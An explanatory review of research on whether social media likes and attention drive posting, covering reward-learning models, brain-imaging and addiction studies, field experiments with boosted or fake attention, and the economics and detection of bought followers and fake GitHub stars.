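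Habitual posting could instead depend on the site's familiar layout. In April 2007 Facebook added a prompt for people to say what they were doing and made friends' posts more prominent. Anderson and Wood compared posting by 5,319 users in the months before and after. People who posted about once a week began posting more often, while daily posters slowed down and later recovered. This is what one would expect if a new layout interrupts a routine, although the effect was very small.

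In *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026) compared seven models of posting by 2,696 Twitter users. In the habit models, people repeat their recent average pace regardless of likes. In the reward-learning models, people post faster when they expect more likes. The models that fitted best combined the two, with a "habit weight" for each user showing how much habit contributed. On a simple weighted average, a user with a habit weight of 70% would wait about 1.7 days if habit pointed to a two-day wait and recent likes pointed to one day. The combined models also fitted better than Lindström and colleagues' model.

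Turner and colleagues also looked for a pattern that only reward learning should produce, because a good fit does not prove that likes matter. When a post gets more likes than the user's recent posts, the user should wait less time before the next post than they did before that one. They simulated users from each model and found this pattern only in simulations that included reward learning. Real users also showed it, but weakly. When likes exceeded expectations by one standard deviation, the change in waiting time fell by 0.031 standard deviations.

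Frequent posters had higher habit weights, as Anderson and Wood would expect, but their reward-learning rates were no lower. They seem to learn from likes as quickly as other people do, but what they learn affects their posting less. In a version of the model with separate rates for good and bad surprises, though, frequent posters responded less to bad ones. In *Habit, Reward, and Social Learning In Online Posting Behaviour*, Sero and Lindström (2026) studied 3.3 million posts by 500 users of Bluesky, a Twitter-like network. In their analysis, posting again reflected both habit and likes, along with the posts that users saw from others.

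### Seventeen million posts

In July 2026 Mirea, Chen and colleagues published the largest of these analyses, *The Reinforcement Effect of Social Media Likes in Depression*. They used more than 17 million posts by 7,736 Twitter users to study whether people posted more the day after their posts received more likes than usual, and whether depression changed this link. The posts came from three sets of users, and the researchers measured depression differently in each.

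| | Users | Measure of depression | Link between likes and next-day posts | Change in the link with depression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 6,046 | A diagnosis the user had mentioned on Twitter | 0.030 | +0.013 |
| Dataset 2 | 601 | One question about the past four weeks | 0.006 (not significant) | +0.026 |
| Dataset 3 | 1,089 | A 20-to-100-point questionnaire | −0.017 | +0.008 |

The figures are in standard deviations and adjust for how much each person had posted the day before. In the first dataset, a rise of one standard deviation in likes per post went with a rise of 0.030 standard deviations in the next day's posts. In the third dataset, people posted slightly less after a day with more likes. Mirea and colleagues suggest that this is because users in that dataset generally received few likes, since the link was more positive among people whose posts usually got more.

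Mirea and colleagues' method may also miss some learning, and they acknowledge that it doesn't capture prediction errors. In Lindström and colleagues' model, people respond to an average that builds up over many posts, so one good day might not make much difference. But if likes were a strong reward for most people, some trace should appear in all three datasets, and it doesn't.

#### How streaks can mislead

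Mirea and colleagues allowed for the previous day's posts because posting is autocorrelated: each day tends to resemble the days just before it. A user who never looks at her likes might alternate between ten-day busy spells, with four posts a day and 20 likes on each, and ten-day quiet spells, with one post a day and 10 likes. The day after a busy day is also busy nine times out of ten, so after a day with 20 likes per post she averages 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 posts. After a day with 10 likes per post she averages 1.3, so likes appear to almost triple her posting even though they have no effect on it.

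The same problem could affect one of Lindström and colleagues' main results. Their estimate of a user's average reward depends on that user's earlier waits as well as on likes, because the model subtracts penalties for effort and time. A run of long waits lowers the estimate, so if long waits come in streaks, the low estimate will "predict" another long wait. The researchers partly addressed this by testing whether past likes improved predictions of the next wait over those based on earlier waits alone, and found that they did on all four sites.

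Allowing for earlier posts does not remove every distortion, because nobody assigned the likes at random. During an election, a political enthusiast may post more for several weeks and also get more likes because the audience is more receptive. Someone planning to post a lot one week might start by answering followers, who then like her posts. In both cases likes would come before extra posts without causing them. Mirea and colleagues also did not know when each like arrived, so they counted it on the day of the post. Only experiments that assign likes or attention at random can rule out these other explanations on a working platform.

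#### Depression

The link between likes and posting was more positive for more depressed users in all three datasets, which was unexpected because people with depression usually respond less to rewards in the laboratory. In the third dataset, however, the estimated link was positive only for people whose depression scores were more than two standard deviations above average, which excludes most depressed users. The result for the second dataset was significant when the researchers divided people into high and low depression, but not when they used the full range of answers.

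In *Do Likes Reinforce Depression?*, a commentary on the study, Huys and Orben (2026) warn that these data cannot show whether depression makes people more sensitive to likes, whether sensitivity to likes worsens depression, or whether something else causes both. They mention a preprint that followed people over time and found that greater sensitivity to likes came before a decline in mental health, but not the reverse. Turner and colleagues found no relationship between their Twitter users' wellbeing and either habit or reward learning. They measured happiness rather than symptoms of depression, so the findings may not conflict.

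### Brain scans and the "dopamine hit"

Popular accounts often say that every like delivers a hit of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other. This claim is based partly on studies using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as brain cells become more or less active. Many of these studies focus on the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens and responds to rewards such as food and money.

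In 2013 Dar Meshi, Carmen Morawetz and Hauke Heekeren scanned 31 people while showing them favourable judgements of themselves and of others. People whose nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to praise of themselves than to praise of others reported more intense use of Facebook. The praise did not come as likes, and in a sample of only 31, a few unusual people can strongly affect a correlation.

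For *The Power of the Like in Adolescence* (2016), Lauren Sherman and colleagues scanned the brains of 32 teenagers as they looked at photographs, including some of their own, in a display that resembled Instagram. The researchers chose how many likes each photograph appeared to have. Several brain regions, including the nucleus accumbens, were more active when the teenagers saw their own pictures with many likes than with few. As in the meme experiment, the likes were counterfeit, so the teenagers' brains were responding to a number they presumably took for other people's approval.

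In *Brain Responses to Peer Feedback in Social Media Are Modulated by Valence*, Wikman, Moisala and colleagues (2022) used fMRI and found that older adolescents' brains responded differently to positive and negative feedback from peers. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues compared the Instagram histories of 96 people aged 18 to 24 with scans of their brain structure. The sizes of several regions, including the amygdala and the putamen, helped predict how sensitive a person's posting was to likes. This analysis was exploratory, and structural scans cannot show how a brain reacts to a like or whether years of likes changed it.

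None of these scans measured dopamine. They measured blood oxygen, which can change in the ventral striatum for reasons other than dopamine release. The region is also active in many situations, so its activity is weak evidence for any one explanation. Positron emission tomography (PET), which uses a radioactive tracer, can measure dopamine activity more directly.

The phrase "dopamine hit" also suggests that dopamine is what makes a like pleasant. Many neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of getting it. They associate dopamine mainly with wanting, and the brain's own opioids and cannabis-like chemicals with liking. In the theory that Lindström and colleagues adapted, a slowly changing background level of dopamine represents the average reward and sets the pace of action. The researchers cite a drug experiment in which raising that level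 made people respond faster, but say they cannot identify the brain mechanism behind posting from their data.

Activity in the ventral striatum when people see likes does not show that likes are addictive. A good meal also activates this region, and most people who enjoy one are not addicted to food. According to a leading theory of addiction, repeated drug use increases wanting while liking stays the same or declines. Addicted people also tend to keep pursuing the drug after it has lost its value to them. A single scan of someone looking at likes cannot show any of these changes.

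Gunschera, Mehrhof and colleagues (2026), in *Does social media use show established neurocognitive signatures of addiction?*, looked for such changes in behaviour. They measured wanting by how willing people were to work for time on an app, because drugs that alter dopamine also alter this willingness. In the first experiment, 95 people worked about as readily for TikTok as for Netflix. They enjoyed TikTok less, so wanting and liking did diverge, but the theory requires the gap to come from increased wanting.

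The second experiment compared 122 people who said they felt addicted to TikTok with 113 who did not. The two groups were about equally willing to work for access to TikTok. The researchers then made it less enjoyable by removing the colour and sound. Participants overall worked as readily for the dull version as for the normal one, which might suggest addiction, but the people who felt addicted were no less responsive to the loss of value than the others, and if anything were more responsive.

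These results are evidence against likening TikTok use to drug addiction, but the evidence for some of the comparisons was weak, and using Netflix as the baseline would hide any compulsion that the two services share. The experiments also did not test likes, because participants were earning viewing time. In March 2026 a US jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed addictive products that harmed young people. Huys and Orben think that if likes were addictive, we would expect people to respond strongly to them and lose interest in other things. Mirea and colleagues' depressed users may fit that description, but nobody measured whether they were addicted.

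## Experiments that give people extra or fake attention

Random assignment removes the distortions that make posting records hard to interpret. If a coin toss decides who gets extra likes, political enthusiasts and people planning a busy week will be about equally common in both groups. Any later difference in posting must then come from the likes or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger.

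Researchers cannot make strangers admire a post, so they either show it to more people who might, or fake the likes and comments themselves. Extra visibility brings real approval, but researchers can't control how much. With fake likes and comments, they can choose the exact amount, but the recipient may notice that the approval isn't real.

### Extra visibility on Twitter

Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, increased the visibility of some tweets in an experiment with 4.9 million Twitter users. They considered inventing engagement figures unacceptable. Twitter ranked tweets for each reader by its estimate of the chance that the reader would engage with them. For two weeks in September 2021, the platform multiplied this estimate by 16 for tweets from a randomly chosen third of the users. A tweet at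 2% then ranked as if it were at 32%, ahead of an unboosted tweet at 20%. The users did not know about the boost and could not see how many people had viewed their tweets, so they noticed only the responses.

Boosted users received 724 engagements on average during those two weeks, compared with 269 for the others. Popular accounts got most of the increase, and the median was 8 in both groups. Over the next two weeks, the others averaged 589 minutes on Twitter. Boosted users spent about 6 minutes more and wrote about 1.7% more tweets.

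Dividing the extra 6 minutes by the extra 456 engagements gives about 0.8 seconds per engagement. Mummalaneni and colleagues prefer a more elaborate estimate of 8.4 seconds, because the simple division assumes that everyone responds equally to each engagement. Suppose a popular user gets 99 extra likes and stays one second longer for each, while an ordinary user gets one extra like and stays 15 seconds longer. Together they stay 114 seconds longer for 100 likes, or 1.14 seconds per like, but their individual rates average 8 seconds. The 8.4-second estimate is likewise an average across users, whereas the 0.8-second figure is an average across engagements. Multiplying 8.4 seconds by 456 engagements would give an extra 64 minutes, over ten times the actual increase.

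Most users did not change their behaviour significantly. For the most responsive 1%, the estimated effect of one engagement was more than 2.12 minutes. These people tended to have older accounts and more followers but used Twitter less regularly. The researchers predicted these individual effects from users' characteristics because they did not observe each person both with and without an extra like. In their model, being in Mexico adds 1.94 minutes to the effect of an engagement, far more than being in any other country. The very high estimates may therefore partly reflect something peculiar to Mexico that month, or a quirk of the model.

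Receiving one engagement also led the average user to give about 0.1 engagements to others. If the recipients responded in the same way, one like would produce about 0.11 further engagements in total (0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so on), so the chain would soon die out. The boost cannot work for everybody, because multiplying every score by 16 would leave the ranking unchanged. The boost may also have brought people new followers, who could have encouraged them to tweet more. The researchers found no sign that this distorted their results but could not rule it out.

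Dean Eckles and colleagues had used a similar approach on Facebook in 2016, changing the site's design to encourage people to give more feedback. *Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) reports that they found 10% more likes and comments led people to write 0.7% more posts. Under the simple formula in the previous section, where the best wait is 2a/r, 10% more likes on each post should produce 10% more posts.

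### A place on the front page

Platforms can also single out work they consider good. Huang and Narayanan (2020), in *Effects of Attention and Recognition on Engagement, Content Creation and Sharing*, tested the effect of this on Behance, a network where artists show their work. Its curators had already approved 8,921 projects for display on the site's main page. In August and September 2015, the researchers took one approved project from each of 658 artists and randomly chose half to appear during the experiment, while the rest had to wait. All the projects had passed the same review, so the recognition was deserved in the curators' view, and only its timing was random.

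In the week after a project appeared, its owner received 43% more views and 66% more "appreciations", Behance's version of likes. The owner also posted about twice as many new projects as usual. After that week the researchers could not detect an increase in posting, even though views were still 25% higher in the fourth week. The artists may have become used to the larger audience.

A sudden burst of posting could just be artists uploading finished work while people are looking. Behance belongs to Adobe, so the researchers could check how long 138 of the artists spent using Adobe's design software. Their use rose by about 28% in the first week. This suggests they were also making new work, although the evidence from such a small group is weak.

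Huang and Narayanan then asked whether the artists were responding to the platform's endorsement or to attention from other users. Statistically, the extra views and appreciations accounted for the whole effect on posting, which suggests that endorsement alone did little. But the researchers did not assign endorsement and attention separately, and artists whose projects drew large audiences may have differed in other ways. This conclusion is therefore less certain than the finding that a place on the main page increased posting.

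### Comments from a thousand bots

Srinivasan used fake attention instead. He created more than 1,000 Reddit accounts and used software to post about 6,000 comments from them, all written by the model behind ChatGPT. Users of Reddit's discussion forums are mostly anonymous, so popularity there rarely brings money or fame. This made it easier to study attention separately from other rewards.

When someone posted in one of 12 selected forums, such as those for cat pictures and two-sentence horror stories, the system randomly assigned the post three added comments, six or none. It prompted the model for short, positive remarks about the post and published them at irregular intervals from different accounts. Srinivasan tracked about 90,000 people, 98% of whom received no added comments. Six thousand comments would be enough for only about 670 people in each of the two treatment groups.

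People who got three fake comments wrote about 15% more posts over the next week than those who got none. Most recipients presumably thought the comments came from people. The recipients' new posts got about as many upvotes as other people's, though the estimate was imprecise.

Six comments had no effect on average. Other users downvoted these comments more often, and replies were 61% more likely to mention bots or ChatGPT, although such accusations were rare in both groups. The same software wrote all the comments, which came from new accounts with no profile pictures, so six cheerful comments may have made people more suspicious than three did. The same thing happened at the Opéra, where the audience laughed at the dancers who always threw the same bouquets.

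To examine this explanation, Srinivasan compared recipients whose added comments drew many downvotes with those whose comments drew few. Those whose comments drew few downvotes posted more. But he made this comparison after seeing the results, and other users decided which comments to downvote. Users of a hostile forum might downvote the comments and also discourage the original poster from returning, in which case the downvotes would not be the cause of the difference in posting.

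The experiment was also smaller than planned. Srinivasan had hoped to treat 100,000 people and to give some of them fake upvotes. Reddit's defences against vote manipulation stopped the upvotes, and moderators and automatic systems banned many of the commenting accounts.

### Awards that changed little

Other researchers have handed out awards and praise, with mixed results. Gordon Burtch and colleagues found in 2022 that anonymous awards led Reddit users to post more. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) did not find this effect in an experiment with 2,442 users. The researchers gave badges worth one dollar from accounts that either looked human or were clearly labelled as bots. Each badge came with a message that praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said that the post had won a lottery.

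The recipient learned from the lottery message that the award was not evidence of esteem. Other readers saw only the badge, so they could still mistake it for a sign of esteem.

None of the eight combinations of account and message increased posting over the next 12 hours. One of them, a lottery award from a bot, appeared to reduce it (p = 0.027 for the number of posts and comments, and p = 0.009 for their total length). Oda and colleagues had planned to adjust for testing many combinations but reported unadjusted figures. Even a standard correction for just the eight comparisons with people who got no award would require the strongest result to have a p-value below 0.05/8, or about 0.006. Neither result meets that threshold, so the apparent reduction may be due to chance.

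Recipients did notice the messages. They were more likely to write back to the apparently human account than to the bot, and more likely to thank it for praise of their logic or integrity than for a lottery win. But the researchers detected no effect of the reason for the award on how much recipients posted.

Oda and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why their results conflict with the earlier study. Burtch's team had about three times as many users, divided into two groups instead of nine. Its awards were anonymous, whereas a signed award with a message may have looked like an invitation to chat. Reddit had also scrapped its award system in 2023 and replaced it with a more commercial one, so the badges may have come to mean less. The researchers could have collected more data but thought it would be unethical, since the awards did not seem to help anyone and the recipients had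 not consented.

Mummalaneni and colleagues mention two more null results. Restivo and van de Rijt (2014) and Gallus and colleagues (2020) varied the feedback that contributors to online forums received and found no significant change in their activity. These experiments were fairly small, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

The Twitter figures show how easily this can happen. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups, researchers need roughly

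people per group = 16 × (s/d)²

where s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Time on Twitter had a standard deviation of about 900 minutes, and the boost added 6. Detecting it would take 16 × (900/6)², or 360,000 people in each group. Adjusting for people's earlier activity reduces this number, but an experiment with a few hundred people still has little chance of finding such a small effect.

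### Artificial followers

*Intrinsic versus Image-Related Motivations in Social Media* (Toubia and Stephen, revised 2013) distinguishes two motives for tweeting. It defines the intrinsic motive as enjoying having people read what you write, and the image-related motive as enjoying being seen to have many followers. Toubia and Stephen separated the two by using the fact that an account's follower count attracts attention even when its owner isn't posting.

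The two motives predict different responses to a larger following. Someone who wants readers should tweet more after gaining a follower, because each tweet becomes more rewarding. Someone who wants a high follower count tweets mainly to attract followers, so they have less reason to tweet once the count is high.

Suppose the pleasure of having F followers is √F, and that each tweet attracts ten more. A person with 100 followers goes from 10 to about 10.49 units of pleasure by tweeting, a gain of 0.49. A person with 10,000 goes from 100 to about 100.05, a gain of 0.05. If the effort of writing a tweet takes away 0.1 units of pleasure, only the person with 100 followers will tweet.

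According to Columbia Business School, the experiment covered about 2,500 people who did not use Twitter commercially. Toubia and Stephen created artificial accounts that followed a random selection of them. Posting at first rose as people gained followers, but fell among those who reached a moderately large following. They concluded that, for most users, image mattered more than having readers, although both motives were present.

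Huang and Narayanan point out a weakness in this design. The artificial followers never liked or shared anything, so a person's follower count rose but responses did not. Someone who noticed this might have concluded that their tweets were getting worse and posted less because they were discouraged, rather than because they had enough followers.

### Diminishing returns

Attention has diminishing returns if each additional like or follower motivates a person less than the one before. For example, if a post's value to its author is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of likes, the first three likes add 1.39 units, while three more on top of 500 add about 0.006.

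This would help explain why people respond less to likes than the simple formula predicts. With logarithmic values, r in the formula 2a/r stands for the value of the likes rather than their number. Doubling the likes on each post from 100 to 200 raises the value from 4.62 to 5.30, which shortens the best wait by about 13% rather than by half. But diminishing returns cannot explain the whole gap. For someone who usually gets 10 likes, an eleventh should still increase posting by about 3.6%, but Eckles and colleagues measured 0.7%. Habit probably accounts for some of the difference.

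Srinivasan's largest body of evidence for diminishing returns comes from posts that went viral. He used records of two billion Reddit posts to compare how often people posted before and after their first post with at least 21 upvotes, a threshold that 80% of posts don't reach. Over the next month, they posted almost three times as often. Those whose post got 21 to 26 upvotes increased their posting about as much as those whose post got more than 531. He found a similar pattern among 9,000 TikTok users.

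These figures come from observational records, so they are less reliable than the experimental results. Srinivasan argues that the timing of a viral post is largely luck, and that posting jumped immediately afterwards, which a gradual improvement in skill would not explain. But posting had already risen slightly in the two days before, so some people may have gone viral because they were posting more.

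On Behance, being featured on the main page raised posting mainly among artists who had received few appreciations. The effect was clearest in the second-lowest quarter, who posted almost three times as many projects as usual in the following week. The Twitter results fit this pattern less well, because the most responsive 1% had more followers than other users. They also used Twitter less regularly, so their response may reflect a weaker habit.

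These people's past popularity was not randomly assigned, and people with large audiences differ from those without them. The cleanest test of diminishing returns is to give similar people different amounts of attention at random. Srinivasan tried this with three and six comments, but suspicion of the six comments spoiled the comparison. Diminishing returns are plausible and fit several data sets, but the experiments have not measured how quickly the returns fall.

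Srinivasan concludes that if the first few likes matter most, a platform can gain by showing people some mediocre posts, because a little attention keeps the writers posting and some of their later posts will be good. He models this as a market in which writers supply posts in exchange for readers' attention. In *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, the political scientist Kevin Munger finds the market analogy more confusing than enlightening, because attention takes the place of prices.

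### Esteem, attention or reach

People may post more after receiving extra likes because they want others to think well of them, to be noticed, or to reach more people with their message. A campaigner who posts about a local election, for example, may not care whether readers admire her, provided they vote. All three motives predict more posting after a successful tweet, so the average effect cannot distinguish between them.

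The measures also make it hard to separate attention from esteem. Mummalaneni and colleagues measured engagement by likes, shares and replies, and counted angry replies the same as kind ones. On Behance, views and appreciations rose together so closely that the researchers could not estimate their effects separately. Srinivasan's comments were all meant to be positive, so recipients got attention and apparent esteem at once. The drop in posting after unpopular comments suggests that attention alone is not enough to keep people posting, but other users' downvotes were not randomly assigned, so they may not have caused the drop.

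A better experiment would randomly give people praise, criticism or neutral questions of the same length, while keeping the number of readers fixed. People who want only attention should respond similarly to all three, while those who want esteem should prefer the praise. Researchers could test whether people want reach by varying the number of readers without changing the comments.

Voggenreiter, Brandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Likes*, put each participant on an imitation of Facebook with six bots that the participants believed were people. Over five days, the bots gave half the participants 24 likes each and the other half one. Those who got one like reported more negative emotions and lower self-esteem, while those who got 24 felt more connected to others. Believing that other people had responded was evidently enough to affect how participants felt.

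Everyone had to post every day to earn a 30-euro payment, so the experiment could not show whether likes affect posting. The researchers also excluded people who did not finish all the tasks, and only 170 of the 275 who registered remained. If feeling ignored made people more likely to drop out, this would distort the results. No participants received a middling number of likes, so it is hard to tell whether 24 likes lifted people's mood or one like lowered it. Voggenreiter and colleagues describe an earlier, much shorter experiment with a middle group. People who received few likes felt worse than those who received a medium number or many, which suggests that being ignored makes people feel worse.

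Hiding like counts could help separate esteem from image. In 2019 Instagram began tests in which onlookers could no longer see how many likes a post had, while its author still could. Users who want to know what friends think lose nothing, but those who want to look popular can no longer display their counts, and unpopular users are spared some embarrassment. But onlookers may also give fewer likes when they cannot see what others have liked, which would change the approval authors receive. In 2021 Instagram announced that some people had found the change helpful and others annoying, and it let users choose whether to hide the counts.

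## Bought followers and likes

The Reddit users in Srinivasan's experiment did not know that software had written the comments they received. People who buy followers know where the followers came from, so they learn nothing from the higher count about what anyone thinks of them. They usually hope to influence other people or ranking algorithms. Onlookers may take the count as a sign of popularity, algorithms may show the account to more people, and clients or investors may pay someone who has a following.

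### From phone number to follower

A seller first needs accounts that seem to belong to different people. *Sneak into Devil's Colony* (Wani, Jabin and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways of getting them. Criminals hijack some accounts, often by tricking the owners into giving away their passwords. They clone others by copying a real person's name and photographs, and invent the rest. Hijacked accounts are the hardest for platforms to detect, because they come with real friends and a real history.

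Anyone who creates a fake account usually has to enter a code that the platform texts to a phone number. Businesses called SIM farms keep thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes, which they sell to people who want accounts in bulk. One card can receive codes from hundreds of platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

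| Country of the phone number | Average price per code | Platform | Average price per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 | Shopify, Grindr | $0.08 |

Codes cost more in Japan and Australia because SIM cards are more expensive there and buyers have to show photo identification. Codes for WhatsApp and Telegram are expensive because users can see which country a phone number comes from, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the 30 days before national elections, the average price rose by 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. Prices for Facebook and Instagram showed no link with elections, since an account registered in one country can post about politics in another without most readers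 noticing.

List prices understate what a working account costs. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large provider worked 21% of the time and codes from another worked more than 90% of the time. If a buyer paid 10 cents for every attempt, including failures, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first provider and 11 cents from the second.

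Sellers save money by reusing resources. *Identity Amortization* (2026) illustrates this with older prices for Google accounts, of 14 cents for a code and 14 to 42 cents for a SIM card. If each card verifies five accounts, it costs only 3 to 8 cents per account. Sellers can also use the same accounts for one customer after another.

A customer chooses a number of followers or likes on a website and pays, and the seller directs that many accounts to follow the customer or like a post. According to a 2022 study by Dek and others, ten euros bought about 90,000 views or 200 comments for a typical post, so one comment cost about as much as 450 views. Chatbots have probably made comments cheaper to produce since then.

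Some sellers use real people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), which examines a marketplace where AI agents can recruit people for tasks, lists a campaign that offered up to 500 people $1 each to follow social media accounts. These followers exist, but they would have followed anyone for the dollar, so their follows are no more evidence of approval than a bot's.

### Devumi and its customers

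Devumi was an American company that sold followers, likes and views until it closed in 2018. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued it the following year. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2019) reports more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers, 32,000 for YouTube views, 4,000 for YouTube subscribers and 800 for LinkedIn followers.

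The law firm Paul, Weiss cites reports that Devumi had at least 3.5 million automated accounts, thousands of which used real people's personal details without their involvement. The Florida Attorney General's Office, in *Company Selling Fake Twitter Followers Permanently Banned* (2019), said Devumi sold hundreds of millions of followers to about 200,000 customers. If it sold 200 million followers using 3.5 million accounts, each account followed an average of 57 customers. At today's price of 10 cents for a verification code on X, verification would cost less than a fifth of a cent per follower sold.

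The customers differed by platform. Actors, athletes, musicians and writers bought Twitter followers to attract companies that pay influencers to promote products. Law firm partners, investment professionals and motivational speakers bought them to look credible to clients. The buyers of LinkedIn followers included banks, consultancies and public relations firms. Musicians bought YouTube views to make their songs look popular.

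In all these examples the customer wants to impress someone else, usually for money. But the FTC's case depended on the followers being a means of deceiving people, so the agency had no reason to describe customers who just liked to see a big number, though there may have been some.

The company paid its owner, German Calas, $2.5 million between 2014 and 2018. He settled with the FTC for the same amount, but MediaPost's *FTC Sanctions CEO Of Company That Sold Fake Followers* reports that he had to pay only $250,000, with the rest suspended.

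### How platforms find the fakes

Reusing accounts keeps prices low but leaves a pattern. If the same accounts keep following the same customers at about the same time, they are unlikely to belong to people who independently liked what they saw.

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) examines fake stars on GitHub, a site where programmers publish software. Users star a project to show appreciation or to bookmark it. Merchants sell stars in lots of 50 or 100, some users trade them, and some companies have offered gifts for them. To find likely fake stars, the researchers searched records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for accounts that starred a single project and then went silent, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within short periods. Sellers find the second pattern hard to avoid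 because they reuse accounts and promise prompt delivery.

The search found 6 million suspected fake stars, just under 2% of the total, and 18,617 projects that had apparently run a campaign to get them. To test the method, the researchers applied it to a known network that used fake stars to spread malware, and it caught 81% of the projects and 76% of the accounts. They also found that about 90% of the suspected projects had since disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. For accounts, the figures were 57% and 4%. Most of the deleted projects seem to have contained malware, so GitHub may have removed many of them for that reason and not because of their stars.

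Platforms can delete fake accounts or silently ignore their likes, but either way they risk punishing innocent people. Fake accounts star well-known GitHub projects to look more natural, so having some fake stars doesn't prove that a project's owner bought them. Hao He and colleagues therefore flagged only projects where fake stars made up a substantial share of the total and arrived in a burst. Even if they were right about 99% of the flagged projects, they would have wrongly accused about 186. Sellers respond to detection by imitating ordinary users more closely, and platforms then have to look for new signs.

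A random star is probably sincere, since suspected fakes made up less than 2% of all stars. A sudden rise in a project's star count is a less reliable sign of approval. In July 2024, about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign.

### Whether counts sway onlookers

Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested the effect of a single false vote in *Social Influence Bias* (2013). On a news site where users voted comments up or down, they randomly gave about 4,000 new comments a false upvote and about 1,900 a false downvote, and left another 95,000 alone. A false upvote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. Over the five-month experiment, it raised comments' final ratings by 25% on average.

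The false downvotes had no lasting effect because, while they led some users to vote the comment down, they led others to vote it up to compensate. Users apparently corrected unfair criticism more readily than unfair praise. The false upvotes worked only for some subjects, including politics and business.

Even one vote makes a large difference to a comment that has few others, so the experiment doesn't show how much someone with 10,000 followers would gain by buying 10,000 more. It also measured votes, which people can cast without thinking much about the comment.

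Changing people's opinions on an important question is harder. In July 2020 researchers showed 1,384 people in Ireland, Italy and the United States six tweets by strangers about Covid-19. Three favoured protecting public health and three the economy. Some participants saw high numbers of likes and retweets on the health tweets, some on the economy tweets, and the rest saw low numbers on all six. Participants then rated policies such as closing the borders. On average, the numbers made no difference to their views.

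Many participants had not noticed the like counts. When asked which side had more likes, only 34% answered correctly. The options were health, the economy, neither and "don't know", so some of the correct answers were probably guesses.

The numbers did appear to influence people who spent at least an hour a day on Facebook or Twitter. Their views moved towards the more popular side by about 0.12 standard deviations. The shift was about 0.38 among those who also remembered correctly which side had more likes, a group that made up about a tenth of all participants. If the views followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.38 would take someone from the middle to about the 65th percentile.

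There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, the researchers asked participants about the likes after they had given their views, and people may remember popularity better when it favours their own side. The researchers checked for this and found it more likely to be a problem among light users than heavy ones. Second, they also studied 740 more Americans, whom they first asked about the number of likes on an unrelated tweet. This reminder should have strengthened the effect if people only needed to notice the numbers, but the effect on heavy users disappeared. The question may have made them suspicious, or the original effect may have been partly chance.

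### Whether bought popularity lasts

On GitHub, He and colleagues followed the same projects for months to see whether fake stars preceded real ones. They used a regression, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding other measured factors constant. Doubling the number of real stars a project gained in one month was associated with about 29% more real stars the next month. Doubling the fake stars was associated with about 5% more real stars the next month and 2% more the month after.

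After that the relationship reversed, and a project with twice as many fake stars from three or more months earlier gained about 3% fewer real stars each month. The researchers suggest that visitors may lose interest when they find few other signs of a healthy project, such as discussions and contributions from other programmers.

These figures do not prove that buying stars eventually does harm. An inexperienced owner with poor judgement might both buy stars and run a project that people abandon for other reasons. The estimates also apply only to projects that survived for several months, whereas 84% of projects with fake campaigns were active for less than ten days. Brief popularity is enough for a criminal who wants a few victims to download malware this week.

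The three studies' results may differ because the onlookers had different things to do. Voting for a comment takes a second, and someone reading a new comment has little besides the existing votes to go on. A person's view about lockdowns also depends on things like their job and health, so a number under a stranger's tweet should matter less. Programmers deciding whether to star a project can initially see little more than its popularity, but they learn more if they try to use it. Bought approval probably works best on quick, easy decisions and loses its effect as better evidence becomes available.

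### Rankings and money

Buyers may want fake likes less to impress readers than to influence the algorithm that decides what readers see. Ranking systems often favour posts that attract engagement, and in the experiment that boosted some users' tweets, a higher position more than doubled the responses they received. If fake likes also moved a post up, they could bring in real likes even if no reader looked at the count.

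The effect of bought followers and likes depends on how well the platform filters them out. Only 78 of the 18,617 GitHub projects with fake-star campaigns, or 0.42%, appeared on the site's Trending page, which highlights projects gaining attention. Hao He and colleagues infer that GitHub's algorithm screens out most of the fake stars. Their records cover only five programming languages, so the true number is probably higher. They also do not report how often similar projects without fake stars reach the page. If those projects rarely get there either, the low figure is weak evidence that the filter works.

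Start-ups have bought GitHub stars to attract investors, who use them to judge whether a product is viable, and some programmers have bought them to improve their chances of getting a job. An investor may rely on the count without ever forming an opinion of the software.

Followers are cheap enough that even a slim chance of winning business can justify buying them. Suppose a consultant spends 10 dollars on followers and would earn 500 dollars from a new client. The purchase breaks even if it raises the chance of winning one client by 2 percentage points (10/500). Such a small effect would be very hard for the consultant or a researcher to detect, so the trade can flourish even if most purchases achieve nothing.

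### What the law forbids

The FTC sued Devumi, but not its customers, under a general ban on deceptive business practices, arguing that the company had given those customers the means to deceive. The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024), in force since 21 October 2024, applies to both sellers and buyers of "fake indicators of social media influence".

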